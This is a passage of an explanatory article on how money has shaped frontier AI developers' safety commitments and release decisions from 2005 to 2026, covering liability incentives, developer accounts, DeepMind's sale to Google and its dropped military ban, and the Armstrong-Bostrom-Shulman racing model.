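# Financial incentives of AI developers from 2005 to 2026, and their effect on safety commitments and release decisions

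## How money can affect a safety decision

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models among the most capable of their time. Most have made safety commitments, which are public promises to test and protect their models, disclose information about them, or delay or withhold their release for safety reasons. They all need a lot of money, mainly for compute, the computing power that trains and runs a model. In 2005 hardly anyone would invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By November 2026 some investors valued a single developer, Anthropic, at about $1.5 trillion ahead of its stock market listing, Reuters reported in The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. People disagree about how much such sums have changed what developers promise, and when and how they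 release their models.

A panel of outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France. Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud can draw on the profits of established businesses, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral began as startups and grew on investors' money. According to the AFP report in NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral and the three Chinese companies produce open models, which anyone can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop closed ones. A developer can withdraw a closed model after release but cannot recall copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

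### Five points of influence

Money can affect a safety decision at five points, and the most visible is the timing of release. Many developers have a safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities in a model to required safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these frameworks. Typically the developer tests what the model can do, adds safeguards, and then assesses the remaining risk. Each step takes time, during which the new model earns nothing and a rival may launch. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a law article about insuring AI developers, cites press accounts of leading firms that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Rushing can also cost the developer money. In a passage quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are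 Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic warned investors that it might discover some capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense".

Developers also have to divide compute and staff between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so using chips for safety experiments reduces how much it can sell. Trout argues that competition draws money to adding data and compute, which reliably improves a model, and to stopping models from inventing facts, which would win customers. Research on rare catastrophes brings no such reward. As evidence, Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions. This effect of question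 wording is thin evidence that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected. Trout also works for an AI insurance company, and the article recommends compulsory insurance.

Money can also affect what a company discloses. A published test result can help competitors, worry customers and give evidence to people who sue. In the Future of Life Institute's grades for information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, while DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D-. Financial pressure can also affect what a company records internally. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurance could help enforce a voluntary industry agreement on controls. If staff reported a safety issue internally under the agreement, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny executives cover against personal liability, according to a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan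 Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Sacks meant this to encourage companies to fix problems, but it also gives them a reason not to put those problems in writing.

People who supply capital usually want votes in the company, and votes determine who makes release decisions. Some developers have tried to separate funding from control. At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. But the founders jointly vote a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). (An S-1 is the registration document for a US share sale.) Such a structure limits what outside investors can demand, but money can still influence the decision if the people with the votes own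 shares themselves.

A developer may also lobby against a safety law because compliance costs money, or for one because rivals would find it harder to comply. When the heads of several American AI firms called for slower development in September 2026, critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits above what open competition would allow. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a game-theory paper on slowing AI development, records this objection.

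### A worked example of limited liability

Self-interest can be enough to keep a firm careful when it bears all the losses from its mistakes. AI developers may not bear all of theirs, because part of the harm from a bad release would be an external cost, one that falls on people who neither sold the model nor bought it. Competition to be first also puts pressure on developers, and formal models such as the one in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treat that pressure separately from the external cost.

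Take a case with invented numbers. A developer worth $100 billion can release a model a month early and earn an extra $1 billion. Early release carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5 trillion in harm. Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability:

- for society, 1/1,000 × $5 trillion = $5 billion
- for the firm, which can lose no more than its own value, 1/1,000 × $100 billion = $0.1 billion

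The firm gains $1 billion against an expected loss of $0.1 billion, so it goes ahead with the release. Society is $4 billion worse off, even with the firm's $1 billion included as a benefit. This can happen even if nobody at the firm is reckless or misinformed.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes how much care people and firms take when they are "judgment proof", meaning they cannot pay the full damages a court awards. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Shavell proved that when the law makes a firm pay for any harm it causes, a firm with few enough assets takes no care, and above that level care increases with assets. The problem is milder when a firm pays only if it was negligent, because taking proper care then frees it from liability.

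Since care increases with assets, a higher valuation would bring the firm's interest in the invented case closer to society's, but a gap would remain. If the firm were worth $1 trillion, its expected loss would equal the $1 billion gain, and at $1.5 trillion it would wait. But it would still release if the extra month were worth $2 billion, and a firm of that size might well earn more from a month than a small one.

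Real companies have moved along this scale quickly. Trout asked in 2025 which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. The technology giants clearly could, many startups plausibly could not, and Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was an uncertain case. By June 2026 Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to figures thezvi quotes from its filing. A $20 billion liability would therefore no longer ruin it, although a $5 trillion loss would ruin any of these companies.

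Trout also objects that the whole calculation treats a firm as caring only about the assets it has today, leaving out future profits and everything that is not money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thinks the race for market share distorts decisions more. The omission could bias the result in either direction, because a founder who dreads a catastrophe will be more careful than the calculation implies, while one who thinks everything depends on winning may be less careful.

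### Forces that make caution pay

Liability still deters harms that a developer could afford to pay for. It may deter AI companies more than it did social media companies, which a 1996 US law largely shielded from claims over what users posted. That protection may be less useful to AI developers because they help produce the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited in the Hindustan Times story.

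Customers can reward safety directly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Amodei has an interest in that being true, but *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a mechanism that would support his claim. In its mathematical model, businesses that build on an AI model bear costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for access to a safer one. This gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among these customers generally raises that investment. However, the main analysis includes only one AI provider. The mechanism also covers only harms that cost customers money, so it gives them little reason to pay extra to protect strangers from a rare disaster.

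Staff have leverage because they are scarce and can leave, and California, where many of them work, does not enforce clauses that bar people from joining a competitor. They will not necessarily use that leverage to push for caution. Trout gives the example of OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in 2023 after the nonprofit's board tried to remove Altman as chief executive.

Insurers could in principle charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them, and they often simulate a model's errors before writing a policy, which amounts to an audit. The sums are tiny so far, with Munich Re offering up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. Many insurers are also retreating. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About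 AI and Insurance Exposures*. Shavell's theory implies that demand should also be weak, since a firm gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. But George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover and that nobody sells it. If he is right, the shortage is mainly due to a lack of supply, though he has a commercial interest as a seller. More insurance would not guarantee more care, because Shavell showed that it can weaken the motive to take care when insurers cannot observe what the customer does.

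Regulators can stop sales. In June 2026 the US government barred Anthropic for a couple of weeks from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, NDTV reports. The prospect of new rules also matters, but those rules would penalize other companies as well as the one at fault. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to an AP story in Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company would then share the damage from its accident with more careful ones.

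### Reading a developer's accounts

Readers need to know a few accounting terms to judge how much money was at stake in a decision. The same company can look very different depending on which term they use.

Recognised revenue is what a company has earned by delivering its service over a past period. Run-rate revenue is the revenue from a recent period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13, multiplies monthly subscriptions by 12 and adds the two, according to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quotes. By this method, a hypothetical company with $1 billion of usage-based sales in 28 days and $0.5 billion of monthly subscriptions would have a run-rate of $19 billion, even if it had earned only $5 billion in the past year. OpenAI may calculate its figure differently, Fortune (2026) cautions, so ranking the two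 companies by run-rate can mislead.

An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running a business exceed its revenue. A net loss also includes financing items, interest and tax. "Adjusted" profit excludes costs that the company considers unrepresentative. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, a net loss of $23.3 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion. The quarter's costs included $2 billion in non-cash charges for a donation-matching programme, a type of cost that companies commonly exclude from adjusted figures.

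Most of Anthropic's net loss was a paper loss caused by a rise in the company's value. Anthropic had raised money with convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. If the shares that a $1 billion note converts into rise to $3 billion, the company owes something worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

A compute commitment is a contract to pay for computing power in future years, often whether or not the company uses it. The Standard puts Anthropic's commitments at $895.4 billion in total, with $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $5.8 billion a month. Anthropic's income depends largely on how much customers use its models, so slower growth than it planned for could leave it short of cash, according to its filing as summarised in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Of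 all the items in the accounts, compute commitments bear most directly on release decisions, because a developer that holds a model back for a month keeps selling its older models but still owes the full bill for that month.

### What would show that money caused a decision

If a developer stands to gain financially from an early release and releases early, that does not show that money caused the decision. Its tests may have found nothing alarming, or its leaders may believe that whoever reaches AGI first will settle humanity's future. Trout thinks the heads of the leading companies sincerely believe this, and leaders who did would hurry even with no money at stake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI catastrophes might come about, makes the general point that competition does not always reduce safety, and that its effects on testing or timing "need to be established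 within the setting being assessed".

Financial explanations are also too easy to find. A profit motive can account for lobbying for a law or against it, and for an early release or a delay that protects the company's reputation before a share sale. Because the motive fits either choice, it does not explain why the company made the one it did.

Internal documents from before a decision can be better evidence of what people weighed, because they were not written for the public, but whoever leaks them or produces them in court has usually selected them. Changes in policy texts are harder to dispute. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared certain danger thresholds. Comparing the old and new wording establishes that a promise changed, and the dates may show that it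 changed around the time of a product launch or funding round, but explaining why it changed requires other evidence.

Stated reasons are most credible when they run against the speaker's interest, but even then the setting matters. Companies about to go public commonly disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The disclosure helps protect them if shareholders later sue. Anthropic's admission to investors that its technology could be catastrophic may therefore be less against its interest than it appears.

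A company's decisions are most informative when they cost it money. If a company gives up sales for the sake of safety, that shows something outweighed the money, at least on that occasion. The size of the loss has to be estimated carefully, because a developer whose chips are already fully occupied with paying customers may lose much less by holding back a new model than the model's likely sales suggest.

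## 2005 to 2015: from useful machine learning to the purchase of DeepMind

In 2005 companies made money from AI by building it into products that did one narrow job well. Google took in about $6.1 billion that year, 99% of it from advertising, and used machine learning (software that improves by finding patterns in data) to help rank search results and choose ads. In *Winning car needs no driver*, a report for the Knight Ridder newspapers, Boyd (2005) called Google search "at bottom, an AI application" and also mentioned programs that spotted bank fraud, evaluated mortgage applications and organized Wal-Mart's supplies. A 2008 Network World article, quoted in Slashdot's *Whatever Happened To AI?* (2008), added film recommendations at Netflix and speech recognition on telephone lines.

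The sellers of these products bore most of the cost of their own mistakes. An ad that nobody wanted earned nothing, and a searcher who got poor results could switch to another engine. Some mistakes hurt other people, such as a borrower who was denied a mortgage because of a bad prediction, but nobody expected a flawed search engine to cause a catastrophe that its owner could not pay for. Developers promised little about safety, and Google's motto, "Don't be evil", did not commit the company to any test or safeguard.

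Two prizes from these years give an idea of what people then considered a large sum. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a $2 million prize for a race between driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in October 2005, according to Scientific American's *Robot Race Backgrounder*. No vehicle had travelled more than about seven miles in the first race, a year earlier. In 2005, 23 vehicles competed, according to R&D World's *It's Not a Mirage*, and five finished the 132-mile course. A Stanford University team won with a converted Volkswagen.

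Netflix offered $1 million in 2006 to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. The prize was about 0.1% of the company's revenue that year, and teams around the world competed for it for almost three years. Netflix paid the winners in 2009 but never used their full system, because it judged that the extra accuracy was not worth the engineering work. In 2010, the threat of legal costs led Netflix to cancel a second contest, which would have released more customer data. Researchers had shown that they could identify some customers in the supposedly anonymous data from the first contest, and a customer had sued over the breach of privacy.

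Many companies avoided calling this work artificial intelligence because the term had a bad history with investors. By 1985 corporations were spending more than $1 billion on AI, mostly on programs that followed rules written by human experts. In 1987 the market for the specialized computers that ran many of these programs collapsed. It had been worth about half a billion dollars. Alan Mackworth, who led the main American association of AI researchers, told Boyd that people had been "embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers", although he thought the field was recovering. A New York Times article from the same month, copied to a mailing list in *Any progress towards AI at all?* (pharos, 2005), described a technology that "for decades has overpromised and underdelivered". In 2007 the entrepreneur Alex Castro told The Economist that even the term "voice recognition" put off investors, who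 associated it, like "artificial intelligence", with systems that had failed to live up to their promises.

### Who was expected to pay for general AI

Investors who were wary of speech recognition had even less reason to fund AGI, which had no product and no agreed way to build one. A few small groups worked on it anyway. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit funded by donations, studied how to make a smarter-than-human AI safe. Its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in the mailing-list discussion in 2005 that this work was "just getting started". Ben Goertzel, who ran a small AGI company called Novamente, paid for research partly through practical projects for customers.

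After giving a talk at Google in 2007, Goertzel explained in *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (Goertzel, 2007) why he doubted that the company had a secret AGI project. He wrote that Google's research director, Peter Norvig, joked that he had entered "human-level intelligence" in the company's planning software under the year 2030. Goertzel thought Google could easily afford an AGI project but had the wrong culture for one. He argued that companies grew large by working on things that made money quickly, whereas AGI required years of thinking about how minds work. He predicted that if Google ever had an AGI, it would "buy it rather than build it".

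Three years later, in *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly*, Goertzel (2010) estimated the cost of his own project. He proposed a team of 33 people at an average of $130,000 a year each, or about $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office would bring this to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. He hoped this would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the abilities of a small child. Moving the work to a cheaper country could bring the total down to $10 million. For comparison, Google took in $25 million about every seven and a half hours in 2010.

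Goertzel had spoken to several people rich enough to fund the project, and said that many of them respected it but lacked confidence that it would work. An AI expert at a local university would probably tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Even the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom many considered wildly optimistic, predicted it for 2029, and Goertzel reckoned that an investor who believed that date would start paying attention in about 2025. He concluded that the field needed an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to change people's minds, as the Soviet satellite had done for space flight, but building one also took money.

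Goertzel's project never got the $25 million, which very probably would not have been enough, given what later systems cost. His post is more useful as evidence that funders expected AGI to bring in nothing until someone had nearly built it. The need for revenue steered research even in a project this small. Goertzel wrote that his team had built about 40% of its design, but had largely chosen the parts that were useful for commercial projects over the ones that mattered most for AGI.

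Some people welcomed the lack of funding. A reader replied to Goertzel that nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe, so a better-funded project would only bring disaster closer. Goertzel answered that researchers would learn about safety by building and testing real systems, and that theorizing without them had achieved nothing.

Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher who would soon help start DeepMind, had suggested a middle course in August 2009. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces a passage in which he criticized the Singularity Institute for what he took to be its plan, a single, centrally coordinated project that would have to prove its design correct. He preferred an organization that would back several teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress. It would develop general ideas about safety in the background, then focus on making one team's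 design as safe as possible when that team began to make serious progress. The plan depends on the funder being willing to change priorities just as the work becomes valuable, and early writing on AI races also gave reasons to doubt that a funder would be.

### DeepMind's first investors

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, had closed his video game company, Elixir, in 2005 after several of its games flopped. Most venture capitalists turned DeepMind down, according to *Why Almost Every Investor Passed on DeepMind* (2026), a blog post by a startup investor who thinks the refusals made sense at the time.

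The founders therefore looked for someone who already believed in AGI. They settled on Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire who paid for the Singularity Summit, a conference about the future of AI. *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there, mainly for the chance of a minute with Thiel. In his talk in August 2010, Hassabis argued that AGI researchers should copy the brain's general methods, such as learning by replaying experiences during sleep, but not its wiring. According to the Millicosm newsletter's *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, Yudkowsky made the introduction to Thiel. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that Hassabis then got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess. He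 said the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same value.

The founders told investors that they would "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis also outlined a plan to fund the company's research by designing games. One early investor described the goal as "finding God's algorithm", according to The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* (2026). DeepMind raised £2 million, including £1.4 million from Thiel. The total was about an eighth of what Goertzel had asked for over five years.

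Several of DeepMind's early backers invested partly because of their hopes or fears about advanced AI, at a time when the prospect of profit persuaded very few people to fund it. Thiel had said in 2009 that his greatest fear about the future was that advanced AI would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. Elon Musk, another early investor, later said that he had invested to keep an eye on developments in AI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who worried about the dangers of AI, joined two later funding rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. Legg himself told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century.

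By late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Mallaby's history. The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, but it makes more sense given what happened in the AI field that autumn.

### Three researchers for $44 million

Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had worked for decades on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples and are loosely modeled on the connections between brain cells. Most researchers had given up on them by 2000. Hinton's university turned down his repeated requests to hire a second professor in the area.

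In 2012 Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and an error meant that all five were wrong. Their network had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The students had trained it in about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The hardware was cheap and the method was public, but few people knew how to make such networks work, so companies began bidding for those who did.

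Baidu, the Chinese search company, made the first offer, $12 million to hire Hinton and his two students for a few years (Metz, 2021, *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy*). Hinton asked whether he could look for other offers, and Baidu agreed. He realized that large companies would pay much more to buy a business than to hire academics, so he set one up with the students. It had no products and no plans to make any. In December 2012, during the field's main annual conference, he auctioned it by email from a hotel room beside Lake Tahoe.

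Hinton kept the four bidders' identities from one another. After each bid, the others had an hour to raise the price by at least $1 million. DeepMind could offer only its own shares and soon dropped out. Microsoft left as the price climbed towards $20 million, came back, and left for good at about $22 million. Google and Baidu continued, and at $24 million a Baidu executive in Beijing took over the bidding from the researcher who had started it. After the price passed $35 million, Hinton shortened the time between bids to half an hour. He paused the auction for the night at $44 million, close to midnight. The next day he announced that it was over and sold the company to Google.

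The price came to almost $15 million per person and was nearly four times Baidu's first offer. It could have gone higher. Baidu was still bidding when Hinton told Google's bidders he was stopping, so they thought he was joking. Metz reports that Hinton and his students cared more about finding the right home for their research than about getting a higher price. Nothing in Metz's account suggests that Hinton was thinking about safety, and the sale had no known safety conditions.

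Metz compares the auction to a starting gun. Each losing bidder had learned that at least one rival would pay tens of millions of dollars for three people. Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, in December 2013 to run a new AI laboratory, and Baidu hired Andrew Ng from Stanford the following May. MIT Technology Review, reporting on Ng's move, said companies were also hiring such experts from each other. Peter Lee of Microsoft said in early 2014 that a top specialist cost about as much as a leading young American football quarterback. By 2015 large technology companies were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, four times as much as in 2010, according to The Economist's *Million-dollar babies* (2016).

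Companies began to invest after seeing a program that labeled photographs, rather than the striking demonstration of general AI that Goertzel had expected to attract funding. They invested because the same technique could improve speech recognition, search and advertising, which already made money. General AI benefited because the people who wanted to build it were often experts in the technique. Profit came long before general AI was built, contrary to what funders had assumed.

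### Google buys DeepMind

DeepMind now had to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. It is unclear how badly it needed a buyer. Hodson writes that it had plenty of cash and did not have to sell. The LessWrong review, drawing on Mallaby's interviews, describes growing financial strain and a founder who disliked spending time on fundraising. These accounts could both be right, since DeepMind may have had enough money to pay its current staff but not enough to match Google's offers to them. Its failed bid for Hinton's company had also shown that its shares were much less attractive than cash.

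In December 2013 DeepMind published a paper about a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from the screen images and the score. It beat earlier programs at six of the games and a human expert at three. According to Hodson, Hassabis had already spent much of 2013 negotiating with Google, so the paper cannot fully explain Google's offer. *Demis Hassabis*, an article by the private bank LGT, nevertheless presents the offer as a response to the paper.

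Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Edge's *Demis Hassabis* calls the deal Google's largest European acquisition up to then. Google did not announce the price, and reports varied. At the time, technology news sites reported either $400 million or more than $500 million, and British newspapers reported £400 million (about $660 million). Hodson later gave $600 million, and *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a review of Mallaby's book of the same title, gives $650 million. Even the highest figure was about 1% of Google's annual revenue.

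Hodson puts the early investors' return on the sale at 5,000%. If that applied to all of Thiel's £1.4 million, he got back about £71 million in a little over three years. Hassabis's shares were probably worth around £100 million. Investors now had an example of a laboratory that had made a fortune for its backers without selling a successful product.

The founders also asked for two conditions, the first known safety commitments in a commercial AI deal. Google could not use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an ethics board would oversee any AGI that DeepMind built. According to Hodson's source, senior barristers in London drew up a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's most important technology. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

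The New York Times reported in 2023 that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had offered the founders more money but would not accept these terms. If so, the founders appear to have accepted less money to get the promises, which suggests that they took them seriously. The amount they gave up is not public, though, and Google had other attractions for a research laboratory, including far more computing power. Google gave up very little in 2014, because the ethics board's main power concerned a technology that did not exist and DeepMind had no military products to sell.

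### What happened to the conditions

Google and DeepMind never published the names of the ethics board's members. Musk hosted a meeting of the board at his rocket company, SpaceX, in August 2015, according to the New York Times. Later press accounts say this group did not meet again. That December, Musk helped found OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google. In 2019, Hodson's sources still described an ethics board with legal power, and one said all three DeepMind founders sat on it. They may have meant a different body from the one that met at SpaceX. Either way, outsiders could not check whether the board did anything.

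DeepMind's health care work tested its independence sooner than AGI did. In 2016 it began developing an app to warn doctors in British hospitals when a patient was getting worse. Suleyman promised that patient data would never "be linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". He also appointed a panel of outside reviewers. One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 over concerns that the panel was mostly for show, according to people Hodson interviewed. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, disagreed and said its members' freedom to speak publicly gave them unusual influence.

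In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division. The partner hospitals got three days' notice before the public announcement. DeepMind said that contracts would move only with the hospitals' consent and that Google could not use the data for other products, so the literal terms of the promise may have been kept. But patients had also heard that DeepMind was separate from Google, and Google ended that separation in the health business when it chose to. The 2014 agreement did not prevent this because, by Hodson's account, it protected only DeepMind's core AGI technology.

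The founders spent years seeking stronger protection through a legal structure similar to a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had rejected the idea and that DeepMind had told its staff in April that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work.

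DeepMind's finances help explain why it had so little leverage. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff and billed other companies owned by Alphabet, Google's parent, £54 million for its services. In 2019 it lost £477 million, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. DeepMind reported its first profit for 2020, but nearly all of its revenue came from Alphabet, which could therefore decide whether DeepMind made a profit. To become independent, DeepMind would have needed to find several hundred million pounds a year elsewhere or persuade Alphabet to keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled.

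The founders did have some power, because Google had bought DeepMind largely for its researchers, many of whom were loyal to Hassabis. A mass departure would have destroyed much of what Google had paid for. But the founders would also have lost money by leaving, because part of their payment from the sale depended on staying for a fixed period. A source told Hodson that Alphabet had extended that period by two years. The founders never publicly carried out a threat to leave. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory in 2023, when competition from ChatGPT had made both laboratories central to its business.

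The ban on military use lasted longer, but Google narrowed it and then dropped it. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that no DeepMind technology would go to military or intelligence uses. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, Google published AI principles and said it would not renew the contract. The principles ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violated international norms, but expressly allowed other work for armed forces. DeepMind's technology increasingly went into Google's general products, which Google sold to governments under these weaker rules. Time magazine reported that almost 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts.

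In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Hassabis, who had insisted on the original ban, co-wrote the post explaining the change. It said that democracies should lead in a worldwide competition for AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. That July the Pentagon awarded Google a contract worth up to $200 million for advanced AI, and similar contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. In December the Pentagon chose Google DeepMind's Gemini as the first model on its new AI platform for military staff. The text of the 2014 agreement is still secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Google broke it, renegotiated it or decided that it no longer applied.

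The contract money alone is a weak explanation for the change, since $200 million is less than 0.06% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. Google had more to gain from its wider cloud business with the US government, including a share in a Pentagon computing contract worth up to $9 billion among four companies, and from good relations with an administration that could regulate it. Hassabis may also have changed his mind, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine and China's rapid progress in AI gave him reason to. The promise had become more expensive to keep since 2014, when DeepMind had nothing to sell to an army. By 2025, keeping it would have meant turning away a customer that Google's competitors were eager to serve.

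## Models of how competition reduces safety, 2008 to 2026

Well before AGI attracted large investments, researchers expected competition to weaken safety commitments. They first thought of this as a problem between governments.

Not every early warning depended on competition. Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) became a standard reference for the dangers of advanced AI. In a draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that by far the greatest danger of AI was that people "conclude too early that they understand it", a mistake that a team can make without rivals or investors.

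Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down to allow time to make it safe, and others replied that competition between countries would defeat this. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute examined how far AI was comparable to nuclear weapons (Shulman, 2009). In a later version, Shulman (2011) argued that a small lead in AI research could bring a huge military advantage, that the research could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and that inspectors would struggle to detect cheating. Countries would therefore gain more from an agreement on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to reach.

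In Shulman's argument, the prize for coming first is military power. The argument also applies to companies if coming first is worth much more than coming second and if skipping precautions lets a company finish sooner.

### The Armstrong model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned those two conditions into a mathematical game, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

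- Each team has a capability c, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners.

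For a company, enmity can be purely financial. Suppose a company would be worth $100 billion if it won, $60 billion if a rival won and nothing after a disaster. Losing the race would cost it 40% as much as a disaster, so e is 0.4. If winning were worth $160 billion and losing still $60 billion, e would rise to about 0.63. But if both values doubled, e would stay at 0.4. In this model, a bigger market makes companies less careful only if it widens the gap between winning and losing relative to the cost of a disaster. Limited liability can raise e to 1, because a company that would go bankrupt if it lost the race has nothing more to lose in a disaster.

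If every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. When the leader's safety is s, the second team can get almost s − Δ if it wins and (1 − e)s if it loses, so it gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e when Δ is less than e, and full safety otherwise.

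If e = 0.4, Δ = 0.1 and the leader sets its safety at 0.5, the second team would get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by losing, but almost 0.4 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4 and winning. To stay in front, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, where the second team gets 0.15 whether it wins or loses and has no reason to cut further. The chance of disaster is then 75%, and both teams are worse off than if the leader had won with full precautions, which would have given the leader 1 and the second team 0.6.

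If μ is 0.3, adding competitors raises the average risk of disaster across many races. With two teams, the average gap between them is 0.1 and the risk is 0.75. With five teams, the average gap between the best two is 0.05 and the risk is 0.875. These figures depend on the values chosen for e and μ, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts.

The risk also depends on what the teams know. For the same μ and e, the formulas give these average risks of disaster:

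| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0.625 | 0.85 |
| Only its own capability | 0.857 | 0.904 |
| Everyone's capability | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because each team might already be so far ahead or behind that cutting safety would be pointless. A team that knows a rival is close can be sure that a small cut would decide the race. The difference in risk is larger when capability matters more. If μ is 1, two teams that know nothing take full precautions and the risk is zero. If they know both capabilities, the average risk is about 35%, all of it from races that turn out to be close. A team that knows only its own capability takes bigger risks the weaker it is, which is dangerous when all the teams happen to be weak.

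This gives developers a reason not to publish how good their models are, even though outsiders need that information to judge the danger. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

### A pledge to give the winnings away

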